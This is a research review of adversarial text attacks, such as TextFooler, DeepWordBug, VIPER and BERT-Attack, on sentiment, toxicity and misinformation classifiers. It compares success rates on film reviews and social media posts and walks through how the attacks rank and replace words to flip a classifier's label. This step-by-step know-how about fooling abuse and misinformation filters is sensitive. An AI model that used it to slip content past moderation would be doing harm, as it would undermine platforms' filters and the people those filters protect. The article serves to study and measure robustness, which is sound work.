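# Adversarial text attacks on benchmark reviews and on social media writing, and how realistic their threat models are

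## How text attacks are built, and how online writing differs from the reviews they are tested on

An adversarial text attack is a small, deliberate change to a text, often to only a few letters or words, that makes a text classifier give the wrong answer without changing what the text means to a person. A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, spam and legitimate email, or abusive and acceptable comments. Companies use classifiers on far more text than their staff could read, and some of the people who write that text would prefer to have it classified differently.

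Adversarial attacks in their present form came from image recognition. Around 2013, researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for anyone to notice could make a neural network misidentify what it showed. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Jia and Liang with applying the idea to neural networks that process text. This was not straightforward, because a pixel can be made one per cent brighter but a word cannot be changed so slightly. Every change to a text replaces one visible symbol with another, and a single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

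Researchers developed most of the well-known text attacks using film and restaurant reviews, but much of the worry behind this work is about social media. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists six uses of social media text that attackers might disrupt: sentiment analysis and the detection of rumours, satire, clickbait and spam, hate speech, and misinformation. Social media posts are full of slang, abbreviations, misspellings and emoji, which are rarer in reviews.

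### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the label a classifier gives to a text x, and c(x) for the label people would give it. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example when three things hold together:

f(x) = c(x), c(x′) = c(x), f(x′) ≠ f(x)

In words, the classifier classifies the original text x correctly, the altered text x′ has the same correct label, and the classifier gives x′ a different label. The change from x to x′ is called the perturbation.

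The middle condition is awkward because only people can check it. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give an example from the older literature on spam. One known trick was to add innocent words to a junk email until a filter let it through. But with enough added words, the email may no longer be spam, in which case the filter is right to let it through.

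A program that tries hundreds of alterations cannot ask a person about each one, so it needs a substitute for c. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a similarity score and requires Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where ε is a preset threshold. Gao and colleagues cap the edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that separate the two texts. Neither measure guarantees that people would still give the text the same label, since a small edit to one well-placed word can reverse a review's verdict. An altered text is valid if people still give it its original label, and natural if they think a person wrote it. These properties are separate, since a review with six scrambled words can be valid and still look very odd.

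The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label it changes. One of the models that Jin and colleagues attacked got 89.8% of test reviews right before the attack and 0.3% afterwards, so the success rate was (89.8 − 0.3) / 89.8, or 99.7%. The rate counts every such change, even when the new label is correct because the perturbation has really turned a bad review into a good one.

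### What the attacker wants, knows and can afford

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Attacks are usually divided by the attacker's knowledge into white-box attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send the model texts (each called a query) and see what it returns.

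The difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on what the model returns. With score-based access, the attacker sees a confidence number, say 0.94 for "negative", and can tell that an edit has helped even if the verdict doesn't change. With decision-based access, the attacker sees only the verdict, so most single edits have no visible effect. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, assumed score-based access because commercial text-analysis services return confidence values to their customers. They also noted that these services limit free use, so an attacker has to consider the cost of queries. A person posting a comment usually sees no score, only whether the comment stays up.

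A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any. With only two labels, these attacks are mathematically the same, but the attacker still cares which way the label changes. Someone who writes abuse gains only when "abusive" becomes "acceptable", whereas a benchmark score normally counts changes in both directions. On a collection of news articles, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real, which is what a propagandist would need.

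In most attack papers, "transfer" means that a text altered to fool one classifier also fools another. This would let an attacker experiment on a private copy and send the real target a single message. The evidence on how often it works is mixed. Gao and colleagues passed altered texts among four closely related networks and saw accuracy fall from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Jin and colleagues tried it among three quite different classifiers of film reviews, and the second model still classified 75% to 90% of the altered texts correctly. Transfer between kinds of text means that an attack method developed on one kind of writing, such as reviews, also works when someone runs it afresh on another, such as tweets, and good results on transfer between models are not evidence of this.

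### TextFooler, worked on one short review

An attack recipe is a full procedure for finding perturbations: which words to change, what to change them to, which limits to respect and how to search. TextFooler, the recipe of Jin and colleagues, is score-based and black-box, and it replaces whole words. Take this invented review:

*A dull script and a clumsy ending.*

Suppose that a classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.94. This number and all the others in the example are made up.

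The recipe first finds which words the model's prediction depends on. It deletes each word in turn, queries the model with the remaining text, and records how far the model's confidence in the original label falls. If deleting a word flips the label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label, but no deletion flips it here. The recipe then discards function words such as "a" and "and", because replacing them would break the grammar, and sorts the rest by score.

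| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" without it | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| clumsy | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| script | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| ending | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The recipe takes "dull" first and collects near-synonyms for it from a table of word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words close together. It keeps up to 50 of the nearest words with a similarity of at least 0.7. Some common tables place "worst" and "better" close together because they turn up in the same kinds of sentence, as TextBugger points out. Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.

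Suppose the list for "dull" contains "boring", "tedious", "drab", "blunt" and "dullness". A part-of-speech filter removes "dullness" because it is a noun and the sentence needs an adjective. A separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns the original sentence and each candidate sentence into vectors, and the recipe drops any candidate whose vector is too far from the original's. This check removes "blunt", which is a synonym of "dull" only when describing knives.

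The recipe now queries the classifier with the three survivors. "Boring" leaves the confidence in "negative" at 0.96, "tedious" at 0.93 and "drab" at 0.74. None of them flips the label, so the recipe keeps the most damaging, "drab", and moves on to "clumsy" with the altered sentence as its new starting point. This time "awkward" gives 0.58, "ungainly" 0.44 and "maladroit" 0.37. Two of these fall below one half and change the verdict to positive. Among words that succeed, the recipe prefers the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, even if another would fool the classifier more thoroughly. Suppose that is "ungainly". The search stops with:

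*A drab script and a ungainly ending.*

Any reader would still recognize this as a negative review. The article is grammatically wrong because the recipe swaps single words without adjusting the words around them. The search took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidate replacements. The attack would have failed if it had run out of important words before the label changed.

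TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per one-sentence film review and 1,134 per full-length review when attacking BERT, a 2018 language model that Jin and colleagues had trained further to classify text. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on the short reviews and from 90.9% to 13.6% on the long ones. The classifiers date from 2019 or earlier, so these figures are no guide to how a current model would do.

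Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the recipe to test what each contributed. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on the short reviews, so most of the attack's effect comes from choosing which words to change. Removing the sentence-similarity check made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 6.2%, but the replacements got worse. For example, faces that were "very expressive" became "very diction". The check helps preserve meaning but lowers the attack's success rate, which is a reason to be careful when comparing the success rates of recipes with different limits.

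### Letter edits, look-alike characters and a language model's suggestions

DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, also ranks words by their effect on the model's score, for instance by replacing each with a marker for "unknown word". It then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Taem" for "Team"), substituting a random letter ("Texm"), deleting one ("Tem") or inserting one ("Tezam"). Most classifiers of the time used a fixed dictionary, often of no more than 50,000 words, and treated anything outside it as the same unknown word. There are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters, so a random misspelling almost always falls outside the dictionary, and the classifier can no longer use the original word.

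DeepWordBug does not try alternative misspellings, which keeps the number of queries low. It also keeps editing until it reaches a set limit, which was 30 edits in the main experiments. In one test set, the emails average 190 words, so 30 edits change about one word in six. In another, the news summaries average 41 words, so the same limit can affect nearly three-quarters of the words. In a ten-word tweet, it would change every word.

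TextBugger has a wider choice of edits. It can put a space inside a short word ("f oolish"), delete an inner letter, swap two inner letters, replace a letter with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. It tries each edit on the model and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. To save effort on long documents, it first classifies each sentence separately and starts with those that most strongly support the current label. Unlike DeepWordBug, it stops as soon as the label changes, and it gives up if the text's similarity to the original falls below a threshold. A white-box version reads each word's importance directly from the model's internals.

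VIPER, which Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, sends no queries. It goes through a text character by character and replaces each one with a lookalike with probability p, which the user sets. In the simplest version, each letter has one fixed substitute, the same letter with an accent or other mark, such as "ĉ" for "c". A harder version draws on up to 20 characters whose official Unicode descriptions name the same letter. VIPER does not identify which words matter and instead changes a great many. Of the recipes described here, it also most clearly resembles what people actually do. Eger and colleagues point to spellings such as "!d10t", which people use to disguise insults, and "1337", an old internet spelling of "leet" in digits.

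*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) goes back to replacing whole words and uses a language model to choose the replacements. It ranks words by blanking out each one in turn and measuring the drop in the target model's score. It then gives the full sentence to BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks, and takes BERT's most probable words at each position as candidates. The word to be replaced stays visible at this stage, because BERT could otherwise turn "I like the cat" into "I like the dog". For sentiment tasks, a filter also removes antonyms, which fit the same position equally well. Because the candidates already suit their context, the attack does not need TextFooler's part-of-speech check. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, it needed 273 queries per text and changed 4% of the words, compared with 743 queries and 13% for TextFooler.

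### The reviews

Four collections of reviews recur in this literature, all of them in English and all with just two labels, positive and negative.

| Test set | What one text is | Average length | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | a whole film review by a site user | 215 words | the user's score out of ten |
| Yelp polarity | a whole review of a restaurant or other business | 152 words | the user's star rating |
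| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | an extract from a film review, usually one sentence | 20 words | the verdict of the full review |
| SST-2 | one sentence from a film review | about 20 words | people who read the sentence |

The IMDB set holds 50,000 labelled reviews. According to the notes to *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011), a score of four or less counts as negative and seven or more as positive, and the set leaves out reviews in between. Stanford, which distributes the set, calls the reviews "highly polar". Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built the Yelp set from 598,000 reviews and also turned star ratings into two labels (*Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, 2015).

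Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, built the Rotten Tomatoes set from 10,662 short extracts of critics' reviews printed on the website. Each extract is labelled with the verdict of its full review, whether or not the extract conveys that verdict. This is a weakness when testing attacks that are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. The TextBugger paper gives the average length as 32 words, while Jin and colleagues give 20. The lower figure agrees better with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a relabelled version of the same material in which three human judges rated every phrase. Its 11,855 sentences average 20.4 words, according to *SentiWords* (2015). SST-2 is the Treebank without its neutral sentences, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). It became widely known as one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a general benchmark of language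 understanding.

Some of these reviews are unpolished. Critics write carefully for publication, but IMDB and Yelp reviewers are ordinary users who have no editor and make typing mistakes. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun remarked that user-written text varies considerably in how carefully it is written, and thought their Amazon reviews were rawer than their Yahoo answers. Still, a reviewer usually tries to explain an opinion to strangers, in whole sentences and at some length, on a topic the website has already fixed.

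Length and strong opinion both help an attacker. Long reviews offer many places to make a change, and ten altered words in 215 are easy to overlook. BERT-Attack found reviews easier to attack than its other tasks, and suggests that the classifiers relied on only a few words in long texts. Leaving out the lukewarm reviews probably increases that reliance, because the remaining reviews are rich in words like "awful" and "superb".

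### Tweets and comments

Informal text, in the sense that matters here, is unedited online writing with slang, abbreviations, misspellings, emoji and irregular spacing or capitals. It is also short. GATE, a text-analysis project at the University of Sheffield, puts the average tweet at only ten tokens, or word-like units, in its teaching slides. The slides also list web addresses, hashtags, usernames, emoticons and switches of language in mid-text among the difficulties. There is plenty of variety within social media. A long forum answer may read much like a Yelp review, and a reply under a video may be a single emoji. Here is an invented post about the last episode of a series:

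*@kaylareads ngl that finale was sooo mid 😭 wat were they thinkin lol #letdown*

"Ngl" stands for "not gonna lie", and "mid" means mediocre. Only five of the fourteen items in the post are dictionary words used in their ordinary sense.

TextFooler's tools fit this post badly. A table of word vectors made from standard English may have no entry for "ngl" or "sooo", and its neighbours for "mid" are likely to be words about the middle of something. A part-of-speech tagger trained on edited sentences is unreliable on about half the line. The sentence-similarity check is also less reliable on short posts. Jin and colleagues observed that their measure becomes more stable above ten words, which is about the length of the average tweet. Each replacement also removes a larger part of a short message.

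Recipes that misspell words are a different case, because "terrib1e" stands out in a film review but might go unnoticed in a post that also contains "wat" and "thinkin". However, a classifier trained on posts has already met many odd spellings and may have learned to recognize some of them, which could make the attack less effective. We cannot determine by reasoning alone which effect is larger.

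Odd spellings also make it harder to tell an attack from ordinary writing. A human-written perturbation is a changed spelling that real users have posted, whether for emphasis ("sooo"), for play or to get past a filter ("!d10t"). Engineers were dealing with such spellings before anyone thought of them as attacks. The standard remedy is normalisation, which converts irregular spellings or characters to a standard form before the model processes them. *Lexical Normalisation for Social Media Text* (Han, Cook and Baldwin, 2013) uses a classifier to find non-standard variants in short messages, then proposes corrections that resemble each variant in sound and form. Normalisation of this kind would turn "thinkin" into "thinking" and might also undo some of DeepWordBug's edits.

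How much harm an odd spelling does depends partly on tokenisation, the step that cuts a text into the units a model works with. The dictionary-based classifiers that DeepWordBug attacked used whole words, with a single unit for every word not in the dictionary. Some other models work on single characters. The one that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built used an alphabet of 70 characters and treated all others as blanks, including emoji and accented letters. BERT and most later language models use subwords, which keep common words whole and break rarer ones into pieces that are in the vocabulary. "Terrible" might be one unit, while "terrib1e" is split into something like "ter", "rib", "1" and "e". The model doesn't lose the word entirely, as the older classifiers did, but it receives fragments that seldom expressed dislike in its training text. Slang and stretched spellings can break up in the same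 way without an attacker, unless they were common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary.

The review experiments therefore don't show whether the recipes can change a classifier's answer on posts like the invented one without changing the message people read. It is also unclear whether someone who wants to get such a post past a filter would use the recipes at all, since most need dozens or hundreds of scored queries for a single text and the writer could retype a word by hand.

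## The same attacks run on reviews and on social media posts

To test whether attacks developed on reviews also work on posts, researchers can run the same recipes on both, against the same models and under the same limits. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) came close to doing this in *TCAB*, although their purpose was to collect many altered texts for training programs that recognize which recipe an attacker used. They attacked several kinds of writing and kept every text that changed a classifier's answer. Their collection, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, contains about 1.5 million successful attacks.

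### Twelve attacks on six collections of text

Asthana and colleagues trained BERT and two later language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six collections of English text. Three are for sentiment analysis: the IMDB and SST-2 film reviews, and 62,356 tweets about climate change labelled positive, neutral or negative. The other three are for detecting abuse: tweets that other researchers had found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary; comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their work; and reader comments from news sites that used the Civil Comments platform.

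They ran twelve attacks from two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, against each model. These included TextFooler, DeepWordBug, VIPER and two versions of TextBugger. The researchers attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly, and allowed each attack at most 500 queries per text.

| Test set | What one text is | Average words | TextFooler success | Mean success of all twelve |
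|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate tweets | a tweet | 17 | 92% | 63% |
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | 19 | 94% | 61% |
| IMDB | a whole film review | 231 | 51% | 44% |
| Hatebase | a tweet | 14 | 83% | 51% |
| Civil Comments | a comment on a news site | 51 | 98% | 79% |

The last column averages the published success rates, with equal weight for each attack. On these averages, climate tweets look much easier to attack than IMDB reviews, but so does SST-2, which also consists of film reviews, most of them written in careful English by professional critics. The SST-2 average is within about two points of the tweets' average, and TextFooler succeeds slightly more often on SST-2 than on the tweets. SST-2 sentences and tweets differ greatly in style but are almost the same length, while the average IMDB review is more than twelve times as long.

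### Why the long reviews held out

TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words in a text. Under the benchmark's limit of 500 queries, this leaves 483 for trying replacements on a 17-word tweet, or about 28 per word, but only 269 on a 231-word review, barely more than one per word. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT without such a limit, TextFooler used between five and eight queries per word, and a full-length review needed more than twice as many queries as the benchmark allowed.

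Their accuracy figures for BERT correspond to a success rate of 87% on the one-sentence reviews and 85% on the full-length ones. Under the 500-query limit, the rates were 94% on the short reviews in SST-2 and 51% on the longer ones in IMDB. The gap between short and long reviews is two points without a limit and 43 points with one. The limit is the most likely reason for the larger gap, though the two experiments also differ in other ways, including how the researchers trained the classifiers.

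If so, attacks that spend fewer queries per word should lose less on long reviews. Five of the twelve fit this well:

| Attack | How it finds a perturbation | Climate tweets | IMDB | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | ranks words with queries, then tries many synonyms | 92% | 51% | −41 |
| TextBugger, black-box | ranks words with queries, then tries a few edits on each | 74% | 57% | −17 |
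| DeepWordBug | ranks words with queries, then makes one misspelling in each | 86% | 74% | −12 |
| TextBugger, white-box | reads each word's importance from the model's internals | 81% | 79% | −2 |
| VIPER | replaces characters throughout, with no ranking | 62% | 88% | +26 |

The two versions of TextBugger are the most useful pair to compare because they share a basic method and differ mainly in whether they need queries to rank the words. They come from different toolkits, however, so other differences could also affect the comparison. VIPER does not rank words, and a longer text gives it more characters to change.

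Two other attacks, HotFlip and a typing-error attack by Pruthi and colleagues, also did worse on IMDB than on the tweets, by 16 and 24 points. HotFlip is a white-box attack, so the effort of ranking cannot explain its result. But both attacks limit how many words they may change, and one or two altered words matter less in a review of 231 words than in a tweet of 17. The IGA attack never succeeded on IMDB or Wikipedia, the collections with the longest texts, apparently because its search could not get started. It succeeded on more than half of the texts in every other collection. Leaving IGA out raises the IMDB average to 48%.

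The IMDB classifiers also took only the first 128 tokens of each review as input, which left out more than half of an average review. Any queries that an attack used to rank words after that cutoff were wasted.

### Other differences between the collections

Length accounts for most of the contrast between IMDB and the tweets, but it does not explain the results on the abuse collections. Hatebase has the shortest texts of all, yet the attacks averaged only 51% on it, against 79% on the much longer Civil Comments. One possible reason is the balance of labels. In Hatebase 83% of the texts are toxic, so a classifier may default to "toxic" even after an attack removes a clue. In Civil Comments only 8% are toxic, so removing the same clue may be enough to switch the output back to "non-toxic". But the Wikipedia comments are 10% toxic and also averaged only 51%, so label balance cannot be the full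 explanation either. The average for the climate tweets, 63%, is also much closer to that for SST-2 than to the 51% for Hatebase, the other collection of tweets.

The collections vary in several other ways that could affect the rates:

- The climate tweets have three labels and the reviews have two, so an attack on a tweet has two wrong answers to aim for.
- The classifiers got only about 80% of unaltered climate tweets right, compared with 87% to 91% of IMDB reviews and 92% to 93% of SST-2 sentences. A model that is often wrong is probably also hesitant about many texts it gets right, and a hesitant answer takes less to overturn.
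- In the abuse collections, the researchers attacked only toxic texts, because few people want their harmless comments taken for abuse. In the sentiment collections, they attacked texts with every label.
- The published counts imply about 94,000 attempts by TextFooler on the climate tweets and fewer than 6,000 on SST-2. The test portion of the climate collection, as the paper describes it, could have supplied fewer than 19,000 attempts across the three models, so the attack must have drawn on other tweets as well.

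Because all this varies at once, we can learn very little about slang or spelling from a two-point difference between tweets and SST-2 sentences. The difference is evidence against any large effect of informality, unless some other difference cancels that effect out.

### Successes that kept the correct label

Some of these successes were invalid because the attack changed the text's correct label. In one of the benchmark's examples, IGA turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier reasonably changed its answer to positive. To estimate how often this happened, Asthana and colleagues paid online workers to rate the sentiment or toxicity of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, with five workers rating each text. The researchers treated the label as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3.

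By this measure, the original label still applied to 48% of the altered climate tweets, 51% of the SST-2 sentences, 52% of the IMDB reviews and about 81% of the texts in each abuse collection. Multiplying these shares by the average success rates gives a rough rate of valid success, which is again about the same for the climate tweets and SST-2, at 31%. The rate is 23% for IMDB, 41% for Hatebase and 64% for Civil Comments.

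Toxic comments probably keep their true label under attack more easily than reviews do, because they tend to be abusive in more than one place. One attack fooled a classifier by changing "moron" to "moon" in a Wikipedia comment, but the comment still called its readers fools with small brains. A one-line film review may have only one word that shows whether it is positive or negative.

The averages hide large differences between recipes. DeepWordBug's misspellings preserved the label in 80% of the IMDB reviews and 48% of the climate tweets. Its rate of valid success is therefore about 59% on IMDB and 41% on the tweets, although its raw rate was higher on the tweets. TextFooler's rate of valid success is about 21% on IMDB and 50% on the tweets. These figures for single recipes come from small samples, at most 45 texts for IMDB and 90 for the other collections.

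The ratings for the tweets are also the least certain. A neutral tweet counted as keeping its label only if its median rating was exactly 3, while positive and negative texts had a range of acceptable ratings. The separate figures for the twelve attacks average 53% on the climate tweets, not 48%, and the paper does not explain the difference. It also does not report ratings of unaltered texts. Tweets are short and often ambiguous, so workers might have disagreed with the original labels of many unaltered tweets too. If so, the 48% understates how well the attacks preserved meaning.

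### News articles and rumour threads

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) sets no limit on queries, which removes the main problem with the IMDB results. Its benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks in detecting misinformation. Three use edited prose: news articles from hyperpartisan or ordinary sources, single sentences from the news that may contain propaganda, and claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The fourth uses Twitter threads about events such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and the classifier has to decide whether a thread began with a rumour.

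They ran eight attacks against four classifiers: a small neural network trained from scratch, BERT, and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma. The table shows the share of texts on which three of the attacks changed the classifier's answer, averaged over the four classifiers. The average lengths come from a follow-up study, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025).

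| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news articles | 314 | 90% | 77% | 33% |
| Propaganda sentences | 22 | 72% | 72% | 26% |
| Claims with evidence | 47 | 83% | 70% | 31% |
| Rumour threads | 146 | 62% | 46% | 19% |

All three attacks did worst on the threads, as did four of the other five. With no limit on queries, the long news articles were among the easiest texts to attack. TextFooler used two to three queries per word on the three kinds of edited prose and about four and a half on the threads.

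Przybyła and colleagues suggest two reasons why the attacks did worse on threads. A thread consists of many posts, each with its own hints about whether the news is credible, so an attacker has to alter several of them. Attacks such as BERT-Attack, which rely on models trained on well-formed text, are also poorly suited to the language of tweets. The second explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DeepWordBug uses no language model and also did worse on the threads. The classifiers' familiarity with odd spelling may have made its misspellings less effective, although the experiment does not separate that effect from the others.

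The altered threads were also less faithful to the originals. BODEGA scores each successful attack from 0 to 1 by multiplying two measures of similarity to the original text, one for meaning and one for spelling. A failed attack scores 0. The best average was 0.56 for the news articles and 0.25 for the threads. Przybyła and colleagues warn that their measure of meaning may be unreliable on tweets, so they also read the 20 highest-scoring attacks by BERT-Attack on the small neural network for each task. Eight of the 20 altered threads had changed so much in meaning that the original label might no longer apply, compared with one of the 20 news articles and none of the propaganda sentences. A news article repeats its message across many paragraphs, so one wrong word matters less than it does in a thread, where the replies wander off the subject and one altered word in the opening post may change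 what the whole thread is about.

The results so far count any change of answer, including changes that make a credible text look like a rumour. When the researchers counted only attacks that made non-credible texts pass as credible, the best score against BERT on the threads rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Against the larger Gemma model, it rose from 0.21 to 0.44, while the score on news articles fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Threads are therefore easier to alter than articles for an attacker who wants to get rumours past Gemma, although articles were easier when every change counted. About a third of the threads are rumours, so the classifiers may favour "credible" in uncertain cases, much as those trained on Civil Comments may favour "non-toxic".

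The Gemma models are also the closest thing in these experiments to the large language models that companies now use as classifiers. They were usually more accurate than BERT but not reliably harder to fool. On the claims with evidence, the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma model and 0.41 against BERT, which gives the paper's headline figure that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful. The difference was smaller on the threads, at 0.44 and 0.39, and on the news articles BERT was clearly easier to fool, at 0.57 against 0.31 for Gemma. The larger Gemma model has seven billion parameters and dates from 2024, and the researchers trained both sizes further on each task, so the results are weak evidence about a much larger current model that receives its moderation rules as written instructions.

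### Short posts about Covid

Fazla and colleagues used a version of BODEGA with a fifth task, in which a classifier separates true from false social media posts about Covid-19. These posts average 43 words, about the same length as the claims with evidence. BERT-Attack changed BERT's answer on 74% of the posts, 77% of the claims, 70% of the propaganda sentences and 44% of the rumour threads. DeepWordBug changed it on 39% of the posts, 53% of the claims, 36% of the sentences and 23% of the threads.

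Word replacement therefore fooled classifiers about as often on short posts as on short edited texts. This suggests that the threads were harder to attack because of their length and structure more than because they came from social media. But the classifier for the Covid posts was trained on 1,130 examples and the one for the claims on 172,763, which seriously weakens the comparison. A classifier trained on so few examples may be easy to fool on any kind of writing.

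Their own attack, an extension of the earlier BeamAttack, works on several partly altered versions of a text at once and can delete words as well as replace them. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98% of the Covid posts and 80% of the threads, but needed an average of 2,629 queries per post and 10,619 per thread. For the attack on BERT's Covid classifier, they took replacement words from a language model trained on tweets, hoping these would suit the posts better.

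The attack did much worse when people judged it. In a shared competition, judges found that only 7% of a sample of its altered texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. One altered claim was that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants". The judges saw only claims with evidence, and nearly all of these were aimed at a classifier trained to resist attacks. The altered social media posts may therefore have been better or worse.

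Fazla and colleagues also noticed that blank-filling models struggle to replace the links, usernames and irregular formatting in threads while keeping the grammar intact. In one thread, the attack replaced a web address with a full stop. In another, it changed "#ParisAttacks" to "#terrorism", a single edit that also changes how the post frames the event. Film reviews seldom contain such items, and recipes developed on reviews have no rules for them.

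### TextFooler on offensive tweets and on Yelp

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) compared tweets and reviews more directly in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of four collections: offensive tweets, hate speech tweets, one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and Yelp reviews. All the classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, but the one for tweets had first been trained on 58 million tweets. Five people with excellent English then compared up to 100 altered texts per collection with the originals and judged whether the meanings were similar.

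Before the human check, TextFooler succeeded on 75% of the offensive tweets and 69% of the hate speech tweets, compared with 96% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences and 91% of the Yelp reviews. TCAB found the opposite pattern, with attacks succeeding far less often on IMDB reviews than on climate tweets. Yelp reviews, like IMDB reviews, are much longer than tweets, but Herel and colleagues mention no limit on queries. Even among the short texts, TextFooler succeeded less often on the tweets than on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and it had to change a larger share of their words (17% and 21%, against 13%). The classifier's long exposure to tweets may have made it harder to fool, or insults may be harder to replace with synonyms than words of praise.

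Counting only the attacks that kept the meaning changes the order again. The rate falls to 20% for the offensive tweets, 27% for the hate speech tweets and 42% for Rotten Tomatoes. For Yelp it drops from 91% to 7%, because the judges accepted only about one altered review in twelve. Both sets of tweets now fall between the two sets of reviews.

These shares are lower than the ones from Asthana and colleagues partly because the judges had to decide whether a text kept its meaning, which is a harder test to pass than keeping its label. A tweet with a different insult may still be abusive without meaning the same thing.

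The ranking also depends on the program that checks whether a candidate sentence is similar enough to the original. Herel and colleagues replaced TextFooler's usual check with one of their own, and the rates after human judgement rose to 31% for the offensive tweets, 46% for the hate speech tweets, 61% for Rotten Tomatoes and 37% for Yelp, which put Yelp ahead of the offensive tweets. But their program was trained partly on Yelp reviews and SST-2 sentences, so it was probably more accurate on reviews than on tweets. A difference in success rates between two kinds of text therefore also reflects how well the attack's tools fit each kind.

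### Classifiers that have learned from tweets

Familiarity with informal writing did not make a classifier more resistant to attack in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (Koenders, Schneider and colleagues, 2021). The study compared BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, with RoBERTa, which was trained on books and news. The researchers trained both to tell true statements from false ones and then attacked about 40 false statements with nine recipes. The average success rate was 72% against BERTweet and 68% against RoBERTa.

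That average shows no benefit from pretraining on tweets. The benefit might be expected to appear first against recipes that misspell words, but their results are mixed. Among statements the model classified correctly before the attack, DeepWordBug succeeded on 91% against BERTweet and 90% against RoBERTa, while TextBugger succeeded on 67% and 77%. The sample is so small that a ten-point gap is about four statements. The statements came from a collection of fact-checks, not from Twitter, so the experiment tests the effect of pretraining data, not how attacks work on informal text.

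The more recent *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does use real tweets. Its attack has full access to a BERT sentiment classifier. On 65% of the negative tweets, the attack either changed the classifier's answer or pushed its confidence in "negative" below one half, typically by replacing two words. But the researchers first corrected misspellings, replaced slang and removed web addresses, which took out much of the informality before the attack began.

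### An experiment that would isolate informality

None of these experiments varies formality while holding everything else constant. An experiment that did would start with pairs of texts that have the same message, the same correct label and about the same number of words, with one written as a post and the other in standard English. Some volunteers could rewrite real posts in standard English while others rewrote review sentences as posts, so that neither version was always the original. The invented tweet about the series finale might be paired with "Honestly, that finale was very mediocre. What on earth were the writers thinking? A real disappointment."

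Informality can affect an attack through the text or through the classifier's training. To separate the two, researchers should train one classifier on posts and another on the same number of formal texts, then attack both versions of every pair on both classifiers. If posts were harder to attack only when the classifier had been trained on posts, the protection would come from training. The researchers should also run the attack with word vectors and a similarity check built from tweets, as well as with ones built from edited English. Otherwise, attacks on posts might fail only because TextFooler had no synonyms for slang such as "mid".

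Both texts in a pair should have the same query limit, and the results should cover several limits, from a handful of queries to several thousand. Raters who do not know which texts were altered would then label all of them, including unaltered posts and formal sentences. Without those controls, it is impossible to tell whether the attack made a label invalid or readers would have disputed it anyway.

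Such a study would not have to be very large. If the attack succeeds on one version and fails on the other in 30% of pairs, detecting a five-point difference in success rate between posts and formal text would take roughly 940 pairs for each combination of attack and classifier. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The computing is cheap, and most of the cost would be paying people to write the pairs and rate the results.

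## What slang, misspellings and emoji do to a model when nobody is attacking it

A model can misclassify a post that nobody has tampered with. Attack success rates exclude these errors because they cover only texts the model originally got right. But someone who wants an abusive comment to stay online benefits equally whether the model misses it unaltered or only after an attack that takes 200 queries.

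Informal writing can cause errors in two ways. Sometimes the tokeniser has no unit for what the person typed, so it either substitutes an "unknown" marker or breaks the word into pieces that mean little by themselves. At other times the tokeniser keeps the word whole, but the word rarely or never appeared in the model's training text, at least not in that sense. The invented tweet about the series finale could cause both kinds of error. A tokeniser may have no unit for the crying emoji, and although it can read "mid", the word doesn't mean "mediocre" in most training text.

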